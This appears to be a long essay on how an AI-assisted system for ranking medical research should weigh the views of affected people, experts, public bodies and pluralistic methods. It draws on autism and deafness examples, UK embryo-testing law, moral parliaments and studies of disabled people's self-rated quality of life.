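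Australia has made joint priority-setting more permanent. *'We have so much to offer'* describes the Australasian Autism Research Council, on which autistic people sit with relatives, service providers, professionals, officials and researchers. The council consulted 1,102 people in 2019 and identified ten broad priorities, then commissioned focus groups to turn five of them into more detailed research questions.

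These methods set priorities *within* a condition. Autistic people can say that anxiety matters more than genes, but they have no special knowledge of how autism compares with sickle cell anaemia. If a system deferred to affected people about everything, it would have thousands of separate priority lists and no way to divide money among them. Each group would also have a reason to put its own condition first.

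### Spectrum 10K

In August 2021 a team led by Simon Baron-Cohen at the University of Cambridge launched Spectrum 10K, a study to collect DNA from 10,000 autistic people and their families, with a budget of £3 million according to Scientific American. Thousands signed up within a week. Other autistic people called for a boycott because they feared the data would help someone develop a prenatal test for autism or try to eradicate it. Their suspicion grew because the grant application listed gene discovery as a main objective, while the publicity had concentrated on wellbeing and on illnesses that often accompany autism.

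The Spectrum 10K team paused the study in September 2021. In the Autism Research Centre's *What the Spectrum 10K Consultation Taught Us*, Baron-Cohen says the team had consulted about a dozen autistic people and family members before the launch. That was standard practice at the time, but he now thinks a dozen was far too few to show the range of views.

An independent consultation followed, co-led by the autistic researcher Karen Leneh Buckle. It drew 531 responses, 358 from people who identified as autistic. In *Spectrum 10K Consultation*, Buckle (2023) reports "no united view", even among autistic people who can speak for themselves. Some wanted the study stopped whatever changes the team made, and others were angry that it had paused. Most thought it might be possible to improve the study. One recommendation was a committee to control access to the data, with autistic members holding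 a majority or a veto.

The team never put this into practice. It closed the study in January 2025, explaining in the Autism Research Centre's *Spectrum 10K* (2025) that larger genetic and health databases had become available during the pause, so it no longer needed new DNA samples. The Health Research Authority's *Spectrum 10K* records that the team destroyed the data and samples it already had.

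So the objectors delayed the study for more than three years, but the stated reason for closing it was scientific. They did influence the team's next proposals, for studies of late diagnosis and autistic women's health, which are much closer to what autistic people say they want. These studies will still use existing genetic databases, where the proposed committee would have no authority. A group that can block one project may only move the work elsewhere, unless it also has a say over the alternatives.

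### Who speaks for affected people

The surveys reach some autistic people much more easily than others. About two thirds of the people in the Scottish survey who gave their education had a degree, and only six participants reported that a supporter helped them answer. Cage and colleagues offered paper copies for people who live with support, but no organisation took up the offer. *Communication Research Priorities for Autism Research* points out that the experiences of speaking and non-speaking autistic people can differ sharply.

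Parents of people with profound autism, who may never speak and may need care all day, often say that self-advocates don't represent their children. One parent in the Spectrum 10K consultation asked why "24/7 carers" so often count for nothing. Other participants replied that parents who aren't autistic may see autism too negatively, and that frightening stories lead them to look for answers that don't help. Some autistic people also rejected the self-advocates' account. One wrote that not everyone is happy to be autistic and that some people "are tortured by it".

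A mother knows better than any stranger whether her autistic son is in pain or sleeping badly. She knows less about whether he would rather not be autistic. An autistic adult who can describe what a noisy room feels like may be a better guide to that. It seems reasonable to let parents speak for people who can't communicate their wishes, but to record the parents' answers separately from those autistic people give themselves.

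Deaf people disagree in a similar way. Someone who grew up signing may want better captions and no cure, while someone who went deaf at 65 and has no friends who sign may badly want to hear again. The example of the three programmes gave deaf people a single set of scores, 2 out of 10 for a cure and 8 for support. Suppose that those are the signers' scores, and that people who went deaf late give 9 to a cure and 5 to support. If *s* is the share of signers in the group, the average scores are

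cure = 2s + 9(1 − s) = 9 − 7s

support = 8s + 5(1 − s) = 5 + 3s

Support comes first only if *s* is above 0.4. Far more people lose their hearing in later life than are born deaf, so asking deaf people could easily put the cure first, because other deaf people would outvote the Deaf community. Separate entries for inherited deafness and age-related hearing loss would help, since the two groups differ in both the causes of their deafness and their opinions. But whenever the members of a chosen group disagree, the system needs a rule for combining their answers, so deference faces the problems of aggregation on a smaller scale.

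### Individuals and parents who choose for themselves

Perhaps nobody has to speak for the group. A deaf adult can accept or refuse a treatment, and parents can accept or refuse a test. On this view, people should decide for themselves and researchers should give them more options. If half of all autistic people want a drug for sensory overload, developing it gives them what they want, and the other half can refuse it.

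This argument works best for an adult who uses something that affects nobody else. It is weaker for genetic research. An autistic woman who gives her DNA to a study consents only for herself, but if the study helps a company develop a prenatal test, other people will use that test. The Spectrum 10K consultation recommended making as much of the study optional as possible and explaining clearly what each kind of data was for. Those rules would help protect participants, but they can't give participants control over what other scientists do with published results.

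Parents also make choices on behalf of their children. Some consultees doubted that non-autistic parents could judge an autistic child's interests. Others wanted the study to include children and adults who can't consent, because it would otherwise miss many autistic people. The consultation's answer was to seek agreement from every child who can understand an adapted explanation, which leaves parents to decide for the rest.

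Having more options can also leave people with too many to choose between. In Britain, parents may use embryo testing to avoid any of more than 2,000 genetic conditions, and sequencing an embryo's whole genome could soon reveal most of them at once. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates UK fertility clinics, discussed this in May 2026. According to the minutes (*Authority meeting*, 2026), HFEA's head of policy said that parents couldn't give fully informed consent to such a test, because a clinic would have to explain every condition and offer counselling about each.

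The main difficulty with widening people's options is that limited money restricts which options get developed. A deaf person can't choose a better captioning system if every laboratory spent its grant on gene therapy. The goal of widening options doesn't help a funder decide which of two to develop first, and counting them wouldn't help either, because ten slightly different embryo tests may matter less than one good painkiller. A system could estimate how many people would use each option and how much they would gain, but then it would be adding up preferences or welfare again.

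### Medical experts and official classifications

Experts can apply the same standard to every condition, whether or not anyone campaigns for it. Patients with a common disease may have a large charity, a celebrity supporter and a friendly politician, while a rare disease with 30 known patients may have no advocates. A disease classification includes both, and specialists can assess either one. The developers of a research-ranking system also need people who know whether a treatment could work.

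Ginexi, in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, argues that scientists should set research priorities. She worked at NIH for 22 years, helping to develop its funding programmes. By 1955 NIH reviewed applications in two stages. Panels of outside scientists scored each application for merit, and then a council of outside experts judged whether it suited the priorities of the institute that would fund it. Ginexi credits this system with advances such as drugs for HIV and treatments for cancers that used to be fatal, and notes that nobody predicted these results when the research began. She argues that scientists can recognise a promising question before the answer is known, while politicians look for what is politically useful.

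The record is impressive, though it can't show how well another system would have done with the same money. Her argument is also a good reason not to cut basic science just because patients rank it low. Someone who wants relief from anxiety can't be expected to know that the best lead will come from a study of fruit flies. (Early-career researchers told Pellicano and colleagues that funders who insist on practical benefits hold back this kind of science.)

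But knowing what causes a condition doesn't tell anyone how good a life with it can be. A geneticist can explain how a variant in the OTOF gene stops the ear from passing on sound without knowing what it is like to grow up in a signing family. In the survey by Pellicano and colleagues, the researchers rated research on autistic people's place in society lower than any other group did, and were more satisfied with the existing pattern of funding than autistic adults or relatives were. The differences were small, but in the direction one would expect from people whose careers depended on that pattern.

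Consistency also means that every system using the experts' classification or scores repeats their mistakes. Tang and colleagues add that clinicians themselves increasingly question whether psychiatric diagnoses are the best way to group people, and that some recent clinical work starts from people's needs instead.

### How the UK decides which conditions are serious

A public body can listen to all these groups and then answer to the public for its decision. HFEA does this for embryo testing. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, as Parliament later amended it, a clinic may test an embryo for an inherited condition only if the case passes two tests:

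1. There is a *particular* risk that the embryo has an abnormality in a gene, a chromosome or the mitochondria, for example because the condition runs in the family.
2. HFEA accepts that people with the abnormality run a *significant* risk of a serious disability, illness or other medical condition.

The provision doesn't define "serious", so HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee considers conditions one by one. A clinic applies, an independent expert reviews the application, and Genetic Alliance, a charity for people with genetic conditions, submits a statement. In HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025), committee members say these statements are important for hearing from patients. According to HFEA's *Approved PGT-M and PTT conditions*, the committee also considers how likely a child is to inherit the condition and what affected people say about it, and anyone with experience of it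 may send comments.

The list grew from over 1,900 conditions in September 2025 to over 2,000 by May 2026, and applications for embryo testing rose from 45 to 84 in the year to March 2026. HFEA checks every five to six years whether treatments now available on the National Health Service make a listed condition less serious, according to its *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 25 September 2025* (2025). It expected the results of the current review in autumn 2026.

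HFEA's *PGT-M conditions* includes at least 20 entries for inherited deafness, so the committee has judged deafness serious many times. One is DFNB9, the form that OTOF variants cause. If the health service began to offer gene therapy for it, HFEA would have to ask whether DFNB9 still belonged on the list. Some Deaf people would welcome the removal, but they would hardly accept the reason, that doctors can now treat deafness.

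The law doesn't leave parents free to disagree. The explanatory notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* set out a ban on preferring affected embryos, so hearing parents may select against deafness but deaf parents may not select for it. Polygenic scores fail the legal test because they don't identify a particular abnormality. In Progress Educational Trust's *Why PGT-P is not lawful in the UK*, the regulator adds that the conditions involved wouldn't meet the requirement of a significant risk. Parents also may not have the embryos scored abroad and use the results to choose one in Britain.

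A research-ranking system could copy much of this process. Parliament wrote the test, HFEA publishes its minutes, and members of the public can watch its meetings. But the list itself would make a poor research ranking. It treats every approved condition as equally serious, and HFEA warns that a condition may be missing only because no clinic has applied to test for it. Being serious enough for parents to avoid is also different from needing research, since a condition could be too mild to justify embryo testing and still deserve a better treatment.

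Accountability can make a public body slow. The HFEA has proposed changes to the law that governs it, but the government left them out of its legislative programme for 2026. Until the law changes, the HFEA has to apply an old test to new technology. In May 2026 its members agreed in principle that a clinic testing for one approved condition could also look for some others. They worried about where to draw the line, and one member thought clinics shouldn't look for conditions that a family has no known risk of.

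### When the government changes its mind

NIH shows the opposite problem. In August 2025 its director set out a strategy for all its institutes, *Advancing NIH's Mission Through a Unified Strategy* (Bhattacharya, 2025), which NIH updated in July 2026. He says that NIH receives more good applications than it can fund, so the institutes also have to consider the agency's priorities. These include nutrition, chronic disease and autism, and are based partly on an executive order and the work of the president's Make America Healthy Again Commission.

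The strategy mentions treatment and care for autism, but its new data programme concentrates on causes, the topic that autistic adults in Scotland ranked last. Ginexi says the procedure for approving funding programmes has also changed. NIH staff used to present an idea to a council of outside experts and public representatives, who voted on it in an open meeting. Now HHS, the health department, has to approve the idea before the council sees it, and colleagues have told her that the White House budget office reviews it too. She reports that NIH posted 83% fewer funding announcements in 2025 than in recent years.

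Ginexi is a critic of the administration, and some of her evidence comes from conversations with former colleagues. There is also a democratic case for the change, since voters can remove a president but not a review panel. But elections give politicians little information about what the public wants from autism research, because very few people vote on that question and those most affected are a small minority of voters.

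Consulting people doesn't guarantee that a public body will act on their views, either. The US committee that coordinates autism research consulted widely before publishing a plan in 2009. Services and research on the whole lifespan together received 6% of American autism funding in 2008, according to Pellicano and colleagues, and about 7.5% from 2017 to 2019, based on the sum of figures from Cage and colleagues.

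AI could make political change more disruptive to research. Every Cure's model scored all its diseases in about an hour, so a new government could reorder a research agenda in an afternoon, while a laboratory needs years to build a programme. Reviewing the ranking at fixed intervals with outside reviewers, as the HFEA does with its list, would be a sensible protection. Developers could also phase in large changes to the ranking, so that an election doesn't end a project's funding halfway through.

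### What a ranking system would have to do

Each form of deference would require the developers to ask different people different questions and to decide in advance what happens when the answers conflict.

| Whom the system asks | What it asks | What it does about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people, with parents answering for those who can't | Which problems matter most, and whether they want prevention, cure, treatment or support | Separates subgroups with different needs, then applies a stated voting rule |
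| Individuals and parents | Which options they would use for themselves or their child | Develops options for both sides until the money runs out, then needs another rule |
| Medical experts | What causes the condition, and which projects could work | Uses a panel or an official classification, and notes where specialists are split |
| A public body | Whether a condition meets a published test, and how much money it should get | Follows the body's decision until a review or a new law changes it |

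No group is the best judge of everything in the table, so it seems better to divide the questions than to choose one winner. If biologists assess the biology and affected people judge the harm, a public body could still divide the budget between conditions. (Letting the AI settle conflicts by its own judgement would be deference too, with the AI as the chosen group.)

The division won't be perfect, because whether a condition is "serious" depends on both biology and values, and whoever controls the budget can overrule everyone else. Suppose biologists say a study of the causes of autism could succeed, autistic adults want research on anxiety, relatives want better ways to teach life skills, and the government wants the study of causes. A system run by a public agency would probably have to follow the government. It could still publish each group's answer and require officials to explain in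 writing any decision to override the people with the condition. Anyone reading the ranking could then see that the study of causes came first because the government wanted it, although autistic adults had asked for research on anxiety.

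## Pluralism: keeping several rankings

A public agency that publishes each group's ranking before overriding it still allocates money by its own ranking alone. Pluralists want the other rankings to count for more. Some would have the system show users all the rankings, and others would give each ranking a share of the budget.

### The case against a single ranking

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that good things often conflict, so people can have more of one only by giving up some of another. He also thought that some goods have no common measure. He wrote that assuming all values can be "graded on one scale" means treating a moral decision as something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

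Even if hearing and life in a signing community conflict, a funder can say that one is worth twice as much as the other, as long as the two share a common measure. Without one, no such figure exists, and a disability weight of 0.215 is falsely precise, at least as a measure of how much worse deafness makes a life.

A funder who pays for gene therapy and turns down a captioning project has treated one as worth more than the other. Berlin could answer that the choice shows only what the funder preferred that day, not that there was a correct measure of their relative worth. He accepted that people have to choose and often have to compromise, and denied only that a formula could make the choice for them.

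Berlin said that human goals are "not all of them commensurable", so many may still be. People can rank brain cancer above the common wart, for example, without a theory of value. His argument therefore supports separate rankings only for the disputed conditions on a disease list, not for all 22,701 entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that his pluralism contains ambiguities that other philosophers have worked to resolve.

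John Rawls reached a similar position without claiming that values lack a common measure. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) starts from the fact that people in a free society hold conflicting religious and moral views. Rawls thought that even reasonable people would keep disagreeing, because the evidence is complicated and their experiences differ. The reference entry *Burdens of judgment* (2015) explains that these causes of disagreement, the "burdens" of its title, are meant to stop people from treating their own view of life as a sufficient reason to coerce others.

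Rawls therefore asks people to propose only terms of cooperation that they believe their fellow citizens, as equals, could reasonably accept. If a hearing majority ranked a cure for deafness near the top because it believed no life without music can be fully good, it could hardly expect Deaf citizens to accept that reason. Deaf activists likewise could not expect hearing parents to accept the value of Deaf culture as a reason to stop work on gene therapy. But nearly everyone can accept that the fatal infant disease deserves research because it kills children in their first year.

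Rawls meant this test for constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and he let citizens vote on ordinary laws according to their own view of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* reports that critics doubt anyone can separate those matters from ordinary laws, since almost everything a government does affects people's rights or their share of resources. A medical research budget could belong to either category. Rawls also thought that a majority decision binds the minority, as long as people voted for reasons others could accept.

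Rawls gives a good reason not to base a public ranking on one contested view of the good life, but he doesn't show that a funder must keep several rankings. A single ranking based only on early death and severe pain might avoid relying on such a view. It would leave the order of the disputed conditions open, and several rankings would be useful for those.

### Three kinds of pluralistic AI

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways an AI system can be pluralistic. The paper is mainly about language models, but the definitions also fit a system that ranks research.

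Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic system gives every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. In the invented comparison with the fatal infant disease, deafness ranks first with a disability weight of 0.2, second with 0.05, and adds no burden with 0. An Overton-pluralistic system would show all three results and explain who might hold each view, so an official would see that the rank depends on the weight.

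Developers have reduced the computing needed to present a range of views. An earlier method combined a general language model with separate models for different communities, then used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give the range of views by itself. The risk is false balance, where a fringe opinion appears beside a common one as if they had equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they say the language models of the time struggled to do this.

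A steerable system ranks by whichever view the user names. Asked for the priorities of autistic adults in Scotland, it should put mental health research near the top and research on the causes of autism near the bottom. It is hard to check that the system follows the view it was given. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one domain, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding gave similarly accurate answers. For example, a ranking system might put anxiety research first for autistic adults only because anxiety is common. It would then rank a common condition too high when they care little about it. A broad label such as "the deaf view" would also combine the views of people who grew up signing with those of people who lost their hearing at 70.

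Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of people would fund the cure for deafness before support, the system names the cure in 70% of its runs. This is useful for simulating a survey but poorly suited to producing one official ranking, because the order would depend on chance. The system could instead report the percentages, but its developers would still have to choose the population. If one person in 500 is deaf, the views of deaf people will hardly show up in a sample of the whole country.

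Ordinary language models may also give too narrow a range of answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into helpful assistants. They measured how far each model's answers were from a population's using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when both give their answers in the same proportions and grows as the proportions diverge. On questions from international opinion surveys, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of LLaMA 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. Lecture slides from Stanford University report a later finding that this training often reduces distributional pluralism. A developer who wants to know how opinion about deafness varies should therefore not rely on asking a chatbot many times.

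### A dashboard that replaced a fixed ranking

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania first built a fixed ranking for drug repurposing. Penn Medicine's *Repurposing Impact Project* describes a version that scored each drug-disease pair on patient impact, biological plausibility and economic impact. The researchers averaged the three scores with equal weights, planned to have experts set better ones, and ran the system on about 50,000 of 5.7 million possible pairs.

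They later decided that an algorithm which keeps some pairs and deletes the rest "fails to account for varying priorities". The University of Pennsylvania dashboard now gives each pair separate component scores, for unmet medical need, economic feasibility, regulatory feasibility and so on. Users choose the weights:

priority = (weight 1 × score 1 + weight 2 × score 2 + …) ÷ (sum of the weights)

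Suppose two drugs are scored for need and economic feasibility. Drug A, which might treat a fatal disease with 300 known patients, scores 9 for need and 2 for feasibility. Drug B, which might treat a common, milder disease, scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, B ranks first, by 6.5 to 5.5. A patients' charity might give need three times the weight of feasibility, and then A ranks first, by 7.25 to 5.75. The charity and a health insurer can use the same data without agreeing on what matters most.

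This is a working form of steerable pluralism, and Every Cure's index allows something similar because users can change its weights. But in both, new weights can't correct a need score that misjudges deafness. A better design would have one need score from the public or from doctors and another from affected people, and let users decide how much each counts. Users also need access to the scores. The dashboard team's downloadable files leave out biological plausibility and unmet medical need, which the team says are temporarily under embargo.

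Berlin might still object, because each choice of weights puts everything on one scale. Sorensen and colleagues concede that systems which trade one value against another are incompatible with the view that some values can't be traded. They describe an alternative that needs no weights and ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. In the example of the three programmes, the public and affected people both give the fatal infant disease 9 out of 10. The public gives the cure for deafness 7 and support 3, while affected people give the cure 2 and support 8. The infant disease comes first because it scores highest with both groups. The system leaves the cure and support unordered because the public scores the cure higher and affected people score support higher.

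This method shows exactly where people agree. It works well with two or three rankings, but with 20, hardly any project would beat another on all of them, so the list would be mostly unordered.

### A say over the categories

All the rankings on a dashboard can share the same mistake. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) describes "ontological flattening", in which developers turn a contested idea into a fixed category or measure, treat it as neutral, and give the people affected no good way to challenge it. Offering varied outputs doesn't solve this. A system could rank research from ten points of view and treat autism as one disease with one need score in all ten. An autistic woman might think that people who can't speak need different research from people like her, but she couldn't express that by moving the sliders.

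Mushkani's examples come from city planning. In one project, 30 community organisations spent two years helping to define what makes a public space inclusive. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then made 37,710 comparisons between images, and the researchers used majority votes to pick a preferred image for each pair. The resulting model did better than the original, but many comparisons had ended in a neutral answer, which might mean that the image showed too little, or that one street was safer and the other more comfortable. Training a model to prefer one image loses that information. Disability surveys that make respondents say which of two people is healthier could lose it in the same way.

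Mushkani distinguishes varied outputs from procedural pluralism, which gives affected people power over the categories, the evidence and the rule for combining judgements. In a system that ranks research, they would help decide whether a condition belongs on the disease list, whether personal testimony counts as evidence alongside clinical studies, and whether the system averages people's scores or takes a vote.

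People can have different degrees of power over a system. Those who are consulted can speak, those who help design it can influence its categories, and those with a veto can stop its release. A right of appeal obliges a named person to answer an objection. In August 2026 the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which supports the work of the FDA, held a public meeting on how to select and prioritise drugs for repurposing. According to the transcript, *Drug Repurposing* (2026), everyone who had asked to comment and then accepted the offer got a chance to speak. The meeting was more open than Every Cure's index, but it was still only consultation.

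*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) scores AI developers on how far affected people can shape their systems, though even this index of pluralism averages four equally weighted areas into one score. It gives no credit for a feedback channel unless the developer publishes what it did with the feedback, which is a useful test of whether consultation has any effect. Applied to a disease list, the test would require the editors to publish each objection, their decision and the reason for it. A Deaf association might still lose, but it would know why and could appeal when the evidence changed.

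The evidence for procedural pluralism is thin. Mushkani draws on three related urban projects and 11 expert interviews, says that health care may work differently, and has not tested whether the proposed audit improves any system. Participants also give up time, often without pay. If a disease has only 30 known patients, they can't send someone to a committee for every database that lists it. Mushkani accepts simple categories where developers document them, keep a record of dissent and allow revision, so it would make sense to reserve the heavier procedures for cases where people dispute a condition's place on the list.

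### Dividing the money

Suppose a funder has 100 units to spend on the three programmes. Both groups give the infant disease their highest score, so both would want to spend everything on it if each extra unit did as much good as the last. But if researchers can use only 40 units well, both groups can agree to spend 40 on it, which leaves them to settle how to spend the other 60.

A pluralist funder could let each group direct a share of the 60 units. If the shares follow population and one person in 500 is deaf, affected people direct 0.12 units, too little to pay for much. If the funder counts everyone with hearing loss as affected, and they make up a tenth of the population, the public puts 54 units into the cure and affected people put 6 into support. This assumes people who lost their hearing late share those scores, which is doubtful. If the two groups get equal shares, the cure and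 support each receive 30 units.

Dividing public money by population gives every citizen the same influence over it, while dividing it equally among the groups recognises that research on deafness matters far more to a deaf person than to most hearing people. But equal shares reward groups for splitting up. If supporters of the cure split into one group for gene therapy and another for better implants, they would control two of three shares, or 40 units, without gaining any members.

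A formula can describe the choice but can't make it. Sorensen and colleagues give one with a dial, α, that sets how much the system cares about inequality between groups:

welfare = (average of each group's benefit^(1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

This example assumes that a group's benefit is its score for each programme times the units spent on it. When α is 0, the formula is a plain average, and the best choice is to spend all 60 units on support. When α is 1, the formula is a geometric mean, and the best split is 17.5 units for the cure and 42.5 for support. As α grows without limit, only the worse-off group counts, and the best split is 30 units each. Someone has to choose α, and people who disagree about deafness will see which values favour their side.

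The formula also assumes that a 7 from the public means the same as a 7 from affected people. Giving each group a share of the money avoids that assumption, because each group spends its share according to its own scores. Shares therefore suit anyone convinced by Berlin better than the formula does.

### Bargaining in a moral parliament

The groups may do better by negotiating than by spending their shares separately. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely it seems. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose new options before voting. They expect a lottery in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so even a large party has a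 reason to make a deal with a small one.

For a research budget, the seats could go to groups of people instead of theories. Suppose someone proposes a fourth programme, on better treatment for ear infections, which the public scores 6 and affected people score 7. Both groups like the programme fairly well, though neither score is the highest in the dispute. The table shows each group's total benefit from the 60 units.

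| Use of the 60 units | Public | Affected people |
|---|---|---|
| 54 cure, 6 support | 396 | 156 |
| 40 cure, 20 ear infections | 400 | 220 |
| 30 cure, 30 support | 300 | 300 |
| 60 ear infections | 360 | 420 |

If the groups start from the population split, both gain by moving to 40 units for the cure and 20 for ear infections. If they start from equal shares, both gain by spending all 60 on ear infections. Maximising a population-weighted sum would rule out the compromise and put everything into the cure, which averages 6.5 against 6.1 for ear infections. Newberry and Ord similarly object that adding up moral theories tends to favour extreme options. A parliament also prevents an improbable view from dominating because its stakes are enormous. If the view that an embryo is a person had a probability of 5%, it would get 5 seats out of 100, however many lost years it implied.

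But the deal depends on how many seats each group has. Real groups also can't copy every part of the method. Newberry and Ord would let the delegates bargain as if a lottery would follow, and then choose the option with the most votes. This trick works only because the delegates are imaginary. A real group, such as a Deaf association, would notice it after the first year. A funder could get the same effect without deception by announcing that the money will be split by a fixed rule if the talks fail.

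Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament which votes on options two at a time can run into the same cycles as majority voting. Considering more decisions together reduces this problem and leaves more room for trades, but makes the bargaining harder. Bargaining over a year's research portfolio seems a reasonable compromise. Newberry and Ord also leave many of the parliament's rules unspecified, and think that specifying them may be as hard as designing an ideal government.

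The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built software that simulates such a parliament for health budgets. In Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues' *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, users state their values, such as how much saving lives matters compared with improving them, while experts judge how far each project serves those values. The software then applies one of eight decision rules. In one test, it gave six invented worldviews equal numbers of seats and divided money among five COVID-19 projects. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports that a rule that maximised total value gave just over half the money to vaccine projects. A rule that protected the least satisfied worldview moved money towards antiviral drugs for severe cases. When the parliament could fund only one project, it chose vaccine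 outreach.

The researchers made up the worldviews and treated all the projects as equally large, so the test can't show which projects a real funder should support. It does show that changing the decision rule can change the portfolio even when nobody's values change. None of the six values concerns whether a disability makes a life worse. Users can add a value that covers this, but only if someone notices it is missing.

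### Objections

A critic can say that pluralism only postpones the choice, because every unit of money still goes to one project and any division of the budget needs a rule. This is largely right. Dividing a budget by shares is a modest kind of aggregation, since people have to agree only on the shares. People who could never agree on whether deafness is a harm might agree to 30 and 30, and the losing side would still get some funding.

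Shares work badly, however, when one group wants to stop another group's project. If autistic adults fear that a genetic study will lead to a prenatal test, funding anxiety research doesn't make up for it. Mushkani proposes "provisional consensus", in which an institution decides, gives its reasons, records the dissent and agrees to revisit the decision. That suits an annual budget, but it helps less with genetic findings, which nobody can withdraw once they are published. For such projects, a veto or a decision by an accountable public body seems better than dividing the money.

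A more practical worry is that most people who open a dashboard will probably leave the sliders where they find them, so whoever sets the starting weights decides for most users. Equal weights, which the Pennsylvania team used at first, aren't neutral, because if a developer divides economic feasibility into two components, economics counts twice. The dashboard could instead open with several rankings side by side and mark the diseases whose position changes most. A funder could still try different weights until its favourite project came first and then cite the dashboard as support. For that reason, a public funder should have to publish its weights before it sees the ranking.

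Some views should get no share. A group that wants money to prove that vaccines cause autism is making a factual claim, and many large studies have found no link. Other exclusions depend on values. Rawls would rule out views that deny other citizens' equal standing, such as a ranking that neglects disabled people's lives because their care is expensive. His test allows the views of both the hearing parent who wants a cure for deafness and the Deaf adult who doesn't.

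Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could poll the public and drop answers with too little support. That would be a mistake for questions about disability, because a 5% threshold would exclude a view that every deaf person held if no hearing people shared it. Developers could instead apply the threshold within the affected group. Mushkani would also have them publish each exclusion decision, the reason for it, who made it and how to appeal.

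Pluralism is also a contested value. Someone who believes that an embryo is a human being won't think it fair to give embryo testing a share of the budget. Rawls admits that people who want politics to follow the whole truth as they see it will reject his approach. Berlin thought pluralism truer and more humane than its rivals, but accepted that later ages might see it as a passing ideal of his own society. So a funder who adopts pluralism should acknowledge that it is taking a side.

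Another argument for it doesn't depend on Berlin or Rawls. Suppose that one group's scores are correct, but the funder can't tell which group's. Spending all 60 units on the cure yields a benefit of 420 if the public is right and only 120 if affected people are. Spending them all on support yields 180 or 480. An equal split yields 300 either way. A funder who believes there is one right answer about deafness could still choose the split as insurance. Doing so gives up the 120 or 180 extra units of benefit that would have come from backing the right group, and a funder who is confident which group is right will not want to give them up.

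## What patients, the public and prospective parents say

A funder who splits the money because nobody can tell whose scores are right would do better to find out, if possible. Researchers have spent decades comparing how patients rate life with an illness with how other people imagine it. More recently, they have asked members of the public which embryos they would test and which they would choose. Adding up people's answers makes little sense if the answers change with the wording of the question, and a funder has reason to defer to a group only if its members know something that others don't.

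### How disabled people rate their own lives

For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said they had a good or excellent quality of life, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. People's ratings, good or bad, depended on whether they had a balance between body, mind and spirit, and good relations with those around them. Nearly half of the group did not call their lives good, so the result is less extreme than the word "paradox" suggests.

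Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a 1994 study in which 86% of people with quadriplegia from a high spinal cord injury rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency staff thought they would say the same if they had such an injury. Not Dead Yet, a disability group that opposes assisted suicide, compiled the list with Gill's advice, and a campaign group has a strong incentive to pick the most striking studies.

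In 2011, American researchers published a survey of 284 people with Down syndrome aged 12 and over, intending to share the results with new and expectant parents. Nearly 99% said they were happy with their lives, 97% liked who they were and 96% liked how they looked. Fewer, 86%, felt they could make friends easily, and most of the others lived in isolating situations.

The researchers found these people through the mailing lists of six non-profit Down syndrome organisations. Families who join such an organisation probably have more support than others, and people with the most severe intellectual disabilities could hardly have filled in the survey, so the 99% isn't an estimate for everyone with Down syndrome. The survey still shows that many people with the condition consider themselves happy. The 70% of Danes who expected a child with Down syndrome not to have a worthy life may not have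 known this.

Other research is less positive. The review *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* covers 39 studies. Only seven clearly reported a good quality of life, though the other 32 didn't necessarily find a bad one. Adults with Down syndrome rated their lives higher than their caregivers did. The review suggests that the adults may have had too few experiences to compare their lives with, and that caregivers may be comparing the adults' lives with their own. Limited experience is a weak reason to prefer the caregivers' ratings, because nobody has tried many kinds of life before judging their own.

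### Rating the same illness from inside and outside

Health economists want a number, and they usually ask for the quality score that goes into a QALY. In one common method, the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with the condition:

quality score = years in full health ÷ equally good years with the condition

Someone who thinks eight healthy years are as good as ten years on dialysis gives dialysis a score of 0.8.

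*Decision-making strategies* cites two well-known comparisons of quality scores. Dialysis patients reported 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. People with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag) reported 0.92, while people without one guessed 0.80.

The average gap is much smaller. *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* (Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2010) combined 30 studies. Patients scored health states 0.05 higher than other people did when using the time trade-off, and 0.04 higher when marking a point on a scale. The two groups did not clearly differ when asked what risk of death they would accept in return for full health. An earlier meta-analysis had found no difference.

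But in most of these studies the patients rated a written description, just as the public did. In the three time trade-off studies where patients rated their own health, the gap was 0.24, compared with 0.02 in the other 22. Three studies are too few to rely on, as Peeters and Stiggelbout acknowledge, but the difference is large enough to reorder a ranking. In the invented comparison, deafness has a disability weight of 0.2. If deaf people's scores lowered that weight by 0.05, deafness would still rank above the fatal infant disease, with 12,000 DALYs to 7,950. If they lowered it by 0.24, deafness would have no burden left and would rank below the infant disease.

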